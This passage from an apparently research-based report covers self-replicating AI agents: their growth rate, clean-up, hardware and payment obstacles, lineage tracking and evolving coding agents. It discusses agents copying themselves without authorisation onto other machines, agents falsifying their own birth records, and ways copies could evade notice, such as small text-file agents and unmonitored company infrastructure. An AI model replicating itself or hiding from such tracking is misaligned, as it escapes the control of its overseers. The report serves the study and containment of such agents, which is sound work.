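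Many copies in this experiment were also only partly independent. Devices too weak to run a language model sent their queries to copies on machines with graphics processors, so cleaning one of those machines could disable several copies.

Patching may protect fewer machines against an AI agent than against an ordinary worm. Guan and colleagues argue that fixing one flaw has usually been enough to interrupt a worm that relies on it, but an agent can look for another weakness. Owners must still secure the same share of machines, but securing each one takes more work.

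People can also lower R by shutting copies down faster. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports how quickly infections with Mirai, malware that turned home routers and cameras into a remotely controlled network, were removed. Within 14 days, 92% of infections were gone when internet providers quarantined the infected homes, compared with 74% when providers did not notify customers. If the rate of removal was constant, the average infection lasted about 5.5 days in quarantined homes and 10.4 days in homes that were not notified.

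A population of AI agents that would otherwise double every five days would have an R of about 0.8 under the faster clean-up and 1.4 under the slower one. If it doubled every three days, it would keep growing under either. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "days" is therefore too vague to show whether such a clean-up would work. AI agents may also be easier or harder to find than Mirai was.

### Hardware, payment and conspicuous transfers

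Critics of the Palisade experiment doubt that an agent could find enough suitable machines. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Air and colleagues accept that only a small share of servers on the internet have processors that could run even the Qwen models.

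File size is another problem. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, told The Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable, Futurism reports. He thinks even a medium level of monitoring could make the results far less alarming. Large files also lengthen the generation time. The 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, but more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

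Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where organisations run AI models. Those places are also the most likely to have the right processors, so the objection is strongest for ordinary office networks, where few machines could run the model anyway.

An agent could also rent its machines. Air and colleagues estimate that hardware for one copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B costs $5 to $8 an hour, so 13,000 copies would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour. One copy of Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A person could afford that, but the agent and each of its copies would need a source of money.

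It also needs an account with a server company. These companies usually want a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, according to Albeu, an Albanian news site summarising a TechCrunch report. *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that models in AISI's initial RepliBench evaluation could start cloud resources but struggled to pass identity checks and set up stable installations. The article adds that these results describe the models of that time, and that people can remove some of the obstacles by giving an agent a budget and permissions.

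Agents inside an AI company might not face these obstacles. Albeu reports that Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models. The company already has the processors and software in place and pays for running them. R could be high there until the spare capacity ran out, though the company could also switch the whole system off.

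The main reply to the critics is that hardware requirements are falling. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough for high-end consumer graphics cards. Household devices far outnumber data-centre servers. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* cites Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices that the site reported on in 2025.

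If each agent needed 15 devices, as in Zhou and Freeman's test with Android TV boxes, a pool that size would hold about 120,000 agents. A population that started with one agent and doubled every three days would fill the pool in about seven weeks. But those boxes ran the model very slowly even when the researchers connected them for the experiment, and boxes in different homes would probably be slower. Cheap hardware makes machines easier to find, but R stays near zero until a model that fits on them can do the copying.

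Some agents can replicate without transferring a model's weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents built with OpenClaw, software that helps a model pursue longer tasks. About 50 kilobytes of text files define such an agent, less than a millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's weights. Sending these files takes almost no time and would hardly show up in network traffic. But copies that use a rented model still depend on its provider, and someone has to pay for access.

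### Growth without evolution

A population with a high R is not necessarily adapting. If all 13,000 agents in Palisade's simulation were identical, the population would have grown without evolving. A population can also evolve at a constant size. In a network with room for only 20 agents, an inherited version of the prompt can still spread if it leads to more copies than another version.

A lineage with an R below 1 is certain to die out only if its copies keep the same R. An inherited improvement could raise R above 1 before the lineage dies out. A higher starting R gives more chances for this, because a founder has on average 1.3 descendants in which such a change could appear at an R of 0.57, and 99 at an R of 0.99.

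## Tracking which copy came from which

A record of which copy came from which would have shown how many generations of copies there were on Zhou and Freeman's eight devices. Researchers need the same record to count the fertile copies each agent leaves and to compare offspring with their parents.

Researchers can log each birth as it happens, or infer descent afterwards from similarities among the copies. In *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models*, Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) explain that people who simulate evolution on computers usually log every parent and child, which gives an exact family tree. Logging gets harder when a simulation runs on many processors at once, because the processors have to keep exchanging reports and lost data leaves gaps. Agents scattered across many machines would pose the same problem, and outside an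 experiment there may be no log at all.

### What a birth record needs

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Tells the copy apart from other copies with identical files |
| Parent's identifier | Links the copy to the agent that produced it |
| Start and stop times | Give the generation time and the agent's lifespan |
| Separate hashes of weights, harness, prompt, memory and tools | Show which parts match the parent's |
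| Log of changes | Shows what changed, by how much, and whether the agent or a person changed it |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and files that differ by even one character almost certainly have different ones. Researchers can therefore measure copy fidelity by counting how many copies have the same hash as their parent. They have to hash the memory when the copy is created, since the memory changes as soon as the agent starts work. The record also needs a log of changes, because hashes don't show how large a change was. Correcting a typo alters the hash as completely as rewriting the whole prompt.

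An agent that writes its own birth record may omit or falsify it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) studies a similar record for agents that hand tasks to one another across different organisations. It considers four ways to falsify the record: adding an entry with no real parent, removing a middle entry and joining the entries on either side, moving an entry to another chain, and rewriting an ancestor's entry after it has descendants. All four can be detected if every entry is digitally signed and includes a hash of its parent's entry, as long as the signing keys stay secret.

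This does not stop an agent with a valid key from naming a false parent. Anyone can calculate the hash of a parent's publicly visible entry, so the child's signature proves only that the child claims the relationship. Liu and Yu solve this by having the parent's side sign as well. In a small test, their software accepted all 30 genuine records and rejected a claim signed only with the child's key. The signatures and checks raised the average task time from 771 to 813 milliseconds, a trivial delay for a replication that takes half an hour.

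If a self-copying agent copies all its files, including its signing key, the child can sign as its parent. Liu and Yu keep the key in the software that hosts the agent, where the agent can't reach it, and an experiment on self-copying agents would have to do the same. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a central service that issues a credential to each child agent and records its parent. Cancelling a parent's credential also cancels those of all its descendants. The service can record only agents that register with it, so a copy that runs without a credential would be missing from the family tree. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, described signatures by both sides as a proposal that nobody had yet put into production.

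### Five identical copies

Suppose a founder makes copies A and B, A makes C and D, and C makes E. All the agents copy their files exactly, except for a list of random numbers that grows by one number with each birth.

| Agent | Parent | Generation | Inherited marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | None | 0 | 41 |
| A | Founder | 1 | 41, 7 |
| B | Founder | 1 | 41, 93 |
| C | A | 2 | 41, 7, 88 |
| D | A | 2 | 41, 7, 15 |
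| E | C | 3 | 41, 7, 88, 52 |

If C's record is missing from the birth log, E's record lists a parent that the log doesn't contain. E then looks like the start of a separate lineage, and A seems to have left no fertile copies when it left one. A forged record can do more harm. If E's record falsely lists B as its parent, B looks fertile and C looks sterile. If B also had a different prompt from the others, an analyst would wrongly credit that prompt with producing a descendant.

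All six agents have identical weights, so without a log, comparing weights can't show which copy came from which. Even if researchers know which agent was the founder, 1,296 family trees fit the six agents equally well. Knowing the order in which the agents started reduces this to 120 (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5), because the first copy must have come from the founder, but the second could have come from either of two agents, the third from any of three, and so on.

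Only one tree fits the inherited marks. They come from hereditary stratigraphy, a method that Moreno, Dolson and Ofria introduced in 2022 for simulated organisms. Each new copy inherits its parent's whole list of marks and adds one random number. To compare two copies, a researcher reads both lists from the beginning until the marks differ. C and D share the marks 41 and 7, so their last common ancestor was in generation 1. E and B share only 41, so their last common ancestor was the founder. Removing the last mark from a copy's list gives its parent's list, which identifies C as the parent of E. The method still works if A has stopped and its files are gone, because its descendants carry its mark.

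Two copies can receive the same mark by chance. If each mark is one byte, with 256 possible values, there is a 0.8% chance that A's mark matches B's or C's matches D's, which would make the tree ambiguous. With one-bit marks, the chance is 75%. In long lineages, chance matches make the common ancestor of two copies look more recent than it was, by one generation on average for one-bit marks and by about 0.004 generations for one-byte marks.

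These figures assume that copies keep every mark. After 100,000 generations the list would be long, so the method discards some of the older marks, which makes the dates less precise. Copies can keep marks at equal intervals throughout their history, or keep more of the recent ones. Moreno and colleagues note that the common ancestors of living organisms tend to be recent, which favours the second approach. In *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024), each simulated organism kept 68 marks at the coarsest setting and 1,239 at the finest. Moreno and colleagues report that the method has worked with millions of agents over millions of generations. At that scale, building the tree becomes the slow part, and *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis* (2025) presents an algorithm meant to speed this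 up.

In these simulations the marks don't affect the organism. An AI agent might read its list and behave differently, so the marks should be kept in a file that the harness copies but never shows to the model. The harness also has to add a new mark at every birth. A copy that loses the file looks like a founder, and one that takes another agent's list looks like that agent's relative. Marks therefore work best as a backup for a log that somebody else keeps.

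### Working out descent from weights

When nobody has planted marks, changes to the weights can show which copy came from which. These changes arise when a model's developer or the agent itself fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstruct family trees from the weights of fine-tuned models. They start by measuring the distance between the weights of every pair of models. In a tree of 21 models, this distance had a 0.99 correlation with the number of steps between the two models in the tree. Because the distance is the same in both directions, it can't be used alone to identify which model is the parent.

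For the direction, they use the number of extreme values among the weights. General training tends to increase that number and specialised fine-tuning tends to reduce it. Their measure is kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest:

kurtosis = mean of (w − μ)⁴ ÷ [mean of (w − μ)²]²

Here w is a weight and μ is the average weight in its layer. In a family of specialised models, the parent should have the higher kurtosis. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link that points the wrong way.

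Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on four collections of 105 image models each and correctly identified between 83% and 100% of the links, including their direction. In a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy was 79%, so the method gave about 25 models the wrong parent. The user has to specify whether each model came from general or specialised training, because this reverses the direction of the links. Researchers running an experiment on agents would usually know this.

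A simpler task is to find out whether two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started training from separate random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, whose order is arbitrary because reordering them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. If two models had separate random starts, similar units would share positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning usually leaves units where they were. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs occupy matching positions. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models had separate starts.

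The 21 models of the same design formed 210 pairs, and the test identified all 69 related ones. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2. Someone could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the model's units, so Zhu and colleagues developed a version that withstands shuffling. It also works on models of different designs and can identify individual shared layers, but its output is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value.

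These tests could show whether an unknown model found on a server belongs to a particular lineage, but not its place in that lineage, since a parent, a sibling and a distant descendant all count as related.

### Working out descent from outputs

A model on a company's server may give researchers nothing except its answers. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treat these answers somewhat like genetic data. They give each model the beginnings of 128 short texts, taken from sets of mathematics or programming problems, and ask it to continue each one 32 times. For two models with probabilities P₁ and P₂ of producing continuation *a* after text *g*, the similarity is

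S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) ÷ √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²]

where the sums cover all the texts and continuations. S is 1 if the models' probabilities are identical and 0 if they never give the same continuation. The distance between them is −log S. Neighbour joining, a standard method in biology, then turns the table of distances into a tree.

Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and it mostly grouped them into their known families. For five descendants of the Mistral 7B model with a documented history, the method produced the correct tree when it used mathematics texts. When it used programming texts, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. Five models are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

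Models can also give similar answers because they were trained on similar texts. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model have different developers but appear close together in the tree. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Zhu and colleagues also found that the outputs of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

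The tree also puts every model at the end of a branch, even if it is the ancestor of others. Biologists can usually place species this way because the common ancestors of living species are extinct, but in a population of agents the founder may still be running. Neighbour joining would also arrange exact copies in a tree, even though their answers differ only by chance, so the branches would not show which copy came from which.

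*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) presents a method for telling parent models from their children without seeing the weights. The method uses the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts, which some model servers report. Fine-tuning a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text, and its descendants tend to inherit the increase. If a developer fine-tunes a model on legal questions and then fine-tunes the result on medical questions, the final model assigns a high probability to both sets of answers, while its parent, the legal model, does so only for the legal ones. The method looks for the tree in which each child differs from its parent by a single new task.

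In 25 trees, most of them with seven models, this method found the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing. At that rate, between one and two of the six descendants in a seven-model tree would get the wrong parent on average. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) criticises an earlier method for needing the fine-tuning data, which dishonest publishers are unlikely to disclose. The same criticism applies to the 74% figure. When Ogawa and colleagues instead used examples that were similar to the training data but not part of it, their method still did better on average than comparing outputs. They also assume that no model is missing from the tree and that all the fine-tuning tasks are known.

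Other recent work tests only whether models are related. *Stemma* (2026) tests a suspect model using only its text answers, but needs fuller access to the possible source. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a set of likely sources at a chosen level of confidence, which reflects the uncertainty better than naming one when several are plausible. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can test whether a model or a piece of text depends on another model, but requires the original training data and a lot of computation.

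| Method | What researchers need | Can it identify the parent? | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited marks | A mark added at every birth | Yes, if copies keep every mark | 0.4% chance that two one-byte marks match (calculated) |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights that differ | Yes | 79% to 100% of links |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | No | All 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Yax and colleagues | Text answers | No | One documented tree of five models, with the root misplaced in one of two versions |
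| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities and fine-tuning examples | Yes | 74% of parents |

For the file-copying agents in the Fudan and Palisade experiments, only a log or inherited marks would give the full order of descent. The weights are copied unchanged, so there are no differences for the other methods to compare unless some of the agents retrain themselves.

### Two million models on Hugging Face

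The largest family trees of AI models trace copies made by people rather than by self-copying agents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models from Hugging Face. Developers who upload a fine-tuned model can add a tag that names its parent, and the researchers built the trees from these tags. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models over five generations. The original model has 18 children, but only two of them have children of their own. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep.

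Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' descriptive labels, such as licence, languages and task. Related models had more similar labels than randomly chosen pairs, and the similarity generally declined with distance in the tree. However, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

Sibling models' labels differ less from each other than from their parent's, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that children tend to change in the same direction. For example, developers often fine-tune a multilingual model for English, so its children lose the same language labels. If each child instead changed 10% of its labels at random, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them and from a sibling in about 19%. The licence changed in 15% of parent-child pairs and the task in 23%.

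These labels are weak evidence about the models themselves. A model whose labels no longer include French may still work in French, and two siblings may share labels because the same software filled them in. About 30% of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation. The researchers also warn that changes to the website affect what developers report.

Missing information also affects the trees. Only 67% of the models have a model card, the page that describes a model. Laufer and colleagues found that most models without cards have no known relatives. Developers report a model's parent in its card, as Ogawa and colleagues explain, so models without cards may have relatives that were never recorded. Horwitz and colleagues estimated that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin.

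Every missing link splits a family, makes a descendant look like a founder and lowers its parent's recorded number of offspring. It also leads researchers to treat some related pairs as unrelated, which makes family resemblance look slightly weaker than it is. Wrong links could make siblings look more alike than they are. This would happen if enough developers named a famous original model instead of the intermediate one they fine-tuned, because a parent and child would then appear in the tree as siblings.

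### When a copy has several parents

In a family tree of models, each model has one parent. But developers can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more, which turns the tree into a network. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent and left them out of their comparison of relatives. They suggest that if merging becomes more common, almost all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected family. Ogawa and colleagues also excluded merges, and Horwitz and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment with them.

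Merging also makes the generation number ambiguous. If one parent is two steps from its founder and the other is five, their offspring could belong to generation 3 or 6. Recording both parents avoids having to choose between the two numbers.

Other parents leave no trace in the weights. A developer can train a student model on a teacher model's answers, which can pass on some of the teacher's traits. Under Zhu and colleagues' test, the two count as independent if the student started from its own random weights. That is correct for their question, but a record of inheritance should list the teacher too. An agent can also copy a prompt from an unrelated agent, much as bacteria can pick up genes from other bacteria.

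A birth record can handle all these cases if it separately records which agent started the copy and where each of the copy's parts came from. Only the first counts towards R. The weights, prompt, memory and tools each need their own parent identifier. Inherited marks can also track parts separately, since Moreno and colleagues note that researchers can attach them to individual genes as well as to whole genomes.

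In the five-copy example, suppose D replaces its memory file with B's soon after it starts. A is still D's parent and the source of its weights, but D's memory now descends from B's. Researchers who compared D's memory only with A's would wrongly conclude that it had changed at random.

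## Inheritance through prompts, memory, tools and code

A birth record can show that D's memory file came from B, but not whether anything in the file affects what D does. Suppose an agent loses several transfers because the target's disk fills up, and it saves a note to check the free space first. Saying that its copies "inherited the note" could mean three things.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The copy has the note | Compare the hash of its memory file with the parent's at birth |
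| The copy uses the note | Look in its log for a disk check before each transfer |
| The copy does better because of the note | Remove the note from a descendant, then transplant it into an unrelated agent |

A matching hash is easy to check, but it doesn't prove that the copy can use the lesson. If the harness loads only the ten newest notes, older ones never reach the model. A different hash doesn't prove that the lesson is gone either, since the parent may have reworded it.

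The log shows that the copy checked the disk, but not whether the note caused it to, since a capable model may check without being told. If 90% of copies with the note check the disk and 85% of copies without it also do, the note has very little effect on whether they check.

To find out whether the note helps, researchers can make two versions of a descendant that differ only in the note and run both many times. They can then add the note to agents from another lineage. The two results together show more than either does alone:

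- If removal hurts and the transplant helps, the note is useful in more than one lineage.
- If removal hurts but the transplant does nothing, the note probably depends on something else in its own lineage, such as a script that it mentions.
- If removal does nothing but the transplant helps, the lineage probably has the same lesson somewhere else, perhaps in its startup script.
- If neither makes a difference, the note has no measurable effect.

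Some of the unrelated agents should receive an irrelevant note of the same length, because extra text can itself change how a model behaves.

If the note raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, these tests need about 95 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the pace of the Palisade tests, those 190 runs would take about 140 hours on one pair of machines.

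An inherited change can run every time without doing anything useful. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe an agent whose ancestors had gone through seven rounds of automated rewriting. Its code included a penalty meant to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the penalty on past runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice, because it left the solutions in the same order.

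### Measuring heritability

Removal tests examine one change at a time. Heritability, or h², covers all the inherited differences in a trait at once. Researchers measure the trait in each parent (x) and its offspring (y), plot the pairs and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the estimate:

h² = Cov(x, y) ÷ Var(x)

Var(x), the variance of the parents' scores, measures how widely those scores spread. Cov(x, y), the covariance, measures how much the scores of parents and offspring rise and fall together. The slope is 1 if offspring score the same as their parents, and 0 if their scores are unrelated to their parents' scores.

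Heritability also predicts how much a population changes when only some of its members reproduce:

expected response = h² × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. Suppose agents average 50 points, the chosen parents average 60 and their offspring average 53. The differential is 10 points and the response is 3, so h² is 3/10, or 0.3. The other 7 points came from things the parents did not pass on, such as luck, a fast machine or knowledge they never saved.

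Luck alone can produce a large selection differential. If 20 identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and each takes a test of 60 tasks, the best will score about 62% on average. Its offspring will still average 50%, so the response to selection is zero. Giving the parents a longer test reduces this effect.

Exact copying doesn't guarantee high heritability, because a prompt that all the parents share contributes nothing to it. A heritability estimate therefore applies only to the population and conditions in which researchers measured it.

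Deliberate edits can move the offspring's average away from the prediction. If every parent improves its copy by 4 points, the offspring in the example average 57 instead of 53. The slope stays the same because all the offspring gain equally. Choosing the parents accounts for 3 points of the 7-point gain, and the edits account for the other 4.

A shared machine can make heritability look much higher than it is. Suppose inherited differences account for 30% of the variance in scores, differences between machines for 40%, and luck for 30%. If every copy runs on its parent's machine, a fast machine raises the scores of both parent and copy, and the slope of offspring scores against parent scores is 0.7. If researchers assign the offspring to machines at random, the slope falls to 0.3. The assignment has to be random because parents on fast machines might otherwise place their copies on other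 fast machines. Biologists use a similar method with birds, swapping eggs between nests.

Shared tasks cause the same error. If one lineage always gets easy tasks and another always gets hard ones, parents and offspring will have similar scores even if they inherit nothing useful. Assigning tasks at random corrects this too.

### Strategies handed down as text

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) describes an early experiment in which language-model agents passed written strategies to later generations. The agents played a game in which one player could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. After each generation, the higher-scoring half of the agents continued, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with higher average scores than groups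 of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which outscored groups of GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs with the same model.

The same rules for handing down strategies had different effects depending on the model. But the researchers' software created the new agents and determined whose strategies they saw, so the agents themselves did not reproduce.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Code changes can accumulate over many more generations. The best-known experiment is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then tests it.

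It begins with an archive that holds a single coding agent. This agent can run commands and edit files, but its editing tool can only show or replace a whole file. The system then repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** A program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. **Propose a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the agent failed and suggests one general improvement.
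3. **Write the change.** The chosen agent edits a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is its offspring.
4. **Test the offspring.** The program gives it 10 programming tasks, with more to follow if it does well. An offspring that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The program discards the others.

The program calculates each agent's weight in the first step as

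w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 50% and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets about 0.05, so it is still occasionally chosen.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the founder. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Luck probably explains part of the best agent's lower score on the full set, since the program had picked it from many agents using only 50 tasks.

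The agents' changes let them view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt. All the agents used models with frozen weights, so the improvement came from the code around the models.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The founder writes every change (no self-modification) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
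| Only the newest working agent reproduces (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent always reproduces | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the founder wrote every change, offspring still inherited their parents' code, and the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points. Inherited code changes can therefore accumulate without the agents getting better at editing. The full system gained 11 points more than this, which may mean that descendants were better editors than the founder. Consistent with this, 51.3% of offspring in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the founder did all the editing.

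Chance could explain some of these differences. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point advantage looks substantial. Repeating the runs of the reduced versions would show whether their scores are as stable, but one full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The archive made the largest difference, because without it one bad edit became the starting point for everything that followed. The archive let the system return to older agents and continue from ones that looked unpromising. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

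### Judging an agent by its descendants

If a poor scorer can have excellent descendants, its own score is an unreliable guide to whether it should reproduce. Cattle breeders have the same problem with bulls, which give no milk, so they judge a bull by its daughters. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, apply a similar idea to coding agents. They score an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

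clade score = tasks solved by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A solved 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 60 of 100. Agent B solved 6 of 10, but its descendants solved only 40 of 100. B scored higher than A, but A's clade, which includes A and its descendants, scored 59% and B's scored 42%. The program would usually choose A, but it adds some randomness, so a clade with few results can still be chosen.

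Wang and colleagues tested how well different scores predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine and another system, SICA, use measures that rely on an agent's own performance, and these had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 when weighted by the number of tests. The clade score had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The researchers left the branch with the best descendant out of the clade score to keep the comparison fair.

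These correlations don't measure h², which is estimated by comparing parents with their immediate offspring. A correlation with the best descendant also depends on how many descendants an agent has, since having more gives it more chances of producing an exceptional one.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, when both began with the same agent and had 800 task attempts. The two-task difference could easily be chance. The Huxley–Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231. It can stop testing a weak agent after a few tasks, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a fixed set.

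### Do the gains carry over?

An inherited change might help only with the model and tasks used to select it. Running an evolved agent's code with another model is a kind of transplant, but it moves all the inherited changes together.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had mixed results when its evolved code was run with a different model. Its best SWE-bench agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the founder's code solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these gains as evidence that the improvements generalise, but each is only about three extra tasks out of Polyglot's 225, too few to rule out chance.

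Both agents also outscored the founder on each other's benchmarks. The one that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the founder's score, and the one that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the founder.

In a larger run, the Huxley–Gödel Machine improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, the evolved agent roughly matched the best human-designed agent. Wang and colleagues didn't test the founder with GPT-5 for comparison, so this result doesn't show how much the inherited changes contributed.

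*Mendel Gödel Machine*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), builds on the Huxley–Gödel Machine and lets agents learn from other lineages. When two agents have attempted the same task, one can study the other's attempt and adapt its own code. The learning agent doesn't copy the other agent's files, so a birth record should list the other agent as it would a teacher model.

This method and the Huxley–Gödel Machine both started from an agent that solved 50.8% of 60 Polyglot tasks. The evolved Mendel Gödel agent reached 93.2% and the Huxley–Gödel agent 77.9%. Liu and colleagues then tested both on other benchmarks without changing them further. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger and harder projects, the starting agent solved 16.7% and the Mendel Gödel agent 26.7%. The Huxley–Gödel agent solved 13.3%, slightly less than the starting agent, despite its 27-point gain on Polyglot.

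Agents evolved on SWE-bench transferred better between models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the founder's code solved 45.0% of the tasks, the Huxley–Gödel agent's solved 70.0% and the Mendel Gödel agent's solved 75.0%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that high costs limited the number of independent runs, so the size of the Mendel Gödel agent's advantage over the Huxley–Gödel agent is uncertain.

The agent with the useless rule came from AIDE², a Weco AI system that improves agents for machine-learning research. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, each of which became the starting point for later proposals. The score on the selection tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

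Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, and it matched or beat the human-designed agent on all of them. One was a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks. These results are stronger evidence of general improvement than a high score on the selection tasks. But the researchers cannot say which inherited components produced the gains and which are leftovers from earlier rewrites. Removing the components one at a time would help to identify them.

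Liu and colleagues tested their system with parts removed. Without learning from other lineages, their method scored 74.6% on Polyglot instead of 93.2%. This shows that the breeding procedure benefits from comparing lineages, but it doesn't show which changes in the final agent are useful. To find that out, researchers would have to remove those changes from the agent.

### Who decides which agent is copied

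| System | What writes the change | How the program chooses the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent, from another model's proposal | By its score and number of working offspring |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | The parent | By the results of its clade |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The parent, sometimes after studying another lineage | By the results of its clade |
| AIDE² | A separate agent | Always the best scorer so far |

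In all four systems, an outside program chooses which agent to copy and provides the computers. None of the agents has to find a machine, transfer its files or start its offspring. The experiments are good evidence that code changes can accumulate down a lineage, but the process is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes an agent less likely to reproduce again each time it has a working offspring, so the number of offspring can't serve as a measure of fitness. An agent that codes better might also be no better at replicating. To test that, researchers would have to put the evolved code into a self-copying agent and count the copies that can also copy themselves.

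*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can edit the procedure it uses to propose and apply improvements. In AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent could take over rewriting other agents. Over three runs of 50 steps each, the agents it improved averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent did the rewriting. The researchers call the result inconclusive, so it is unclear whether AIDE² agents inherit a better ability to improve their successors.

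### When memory and tools change for the worse

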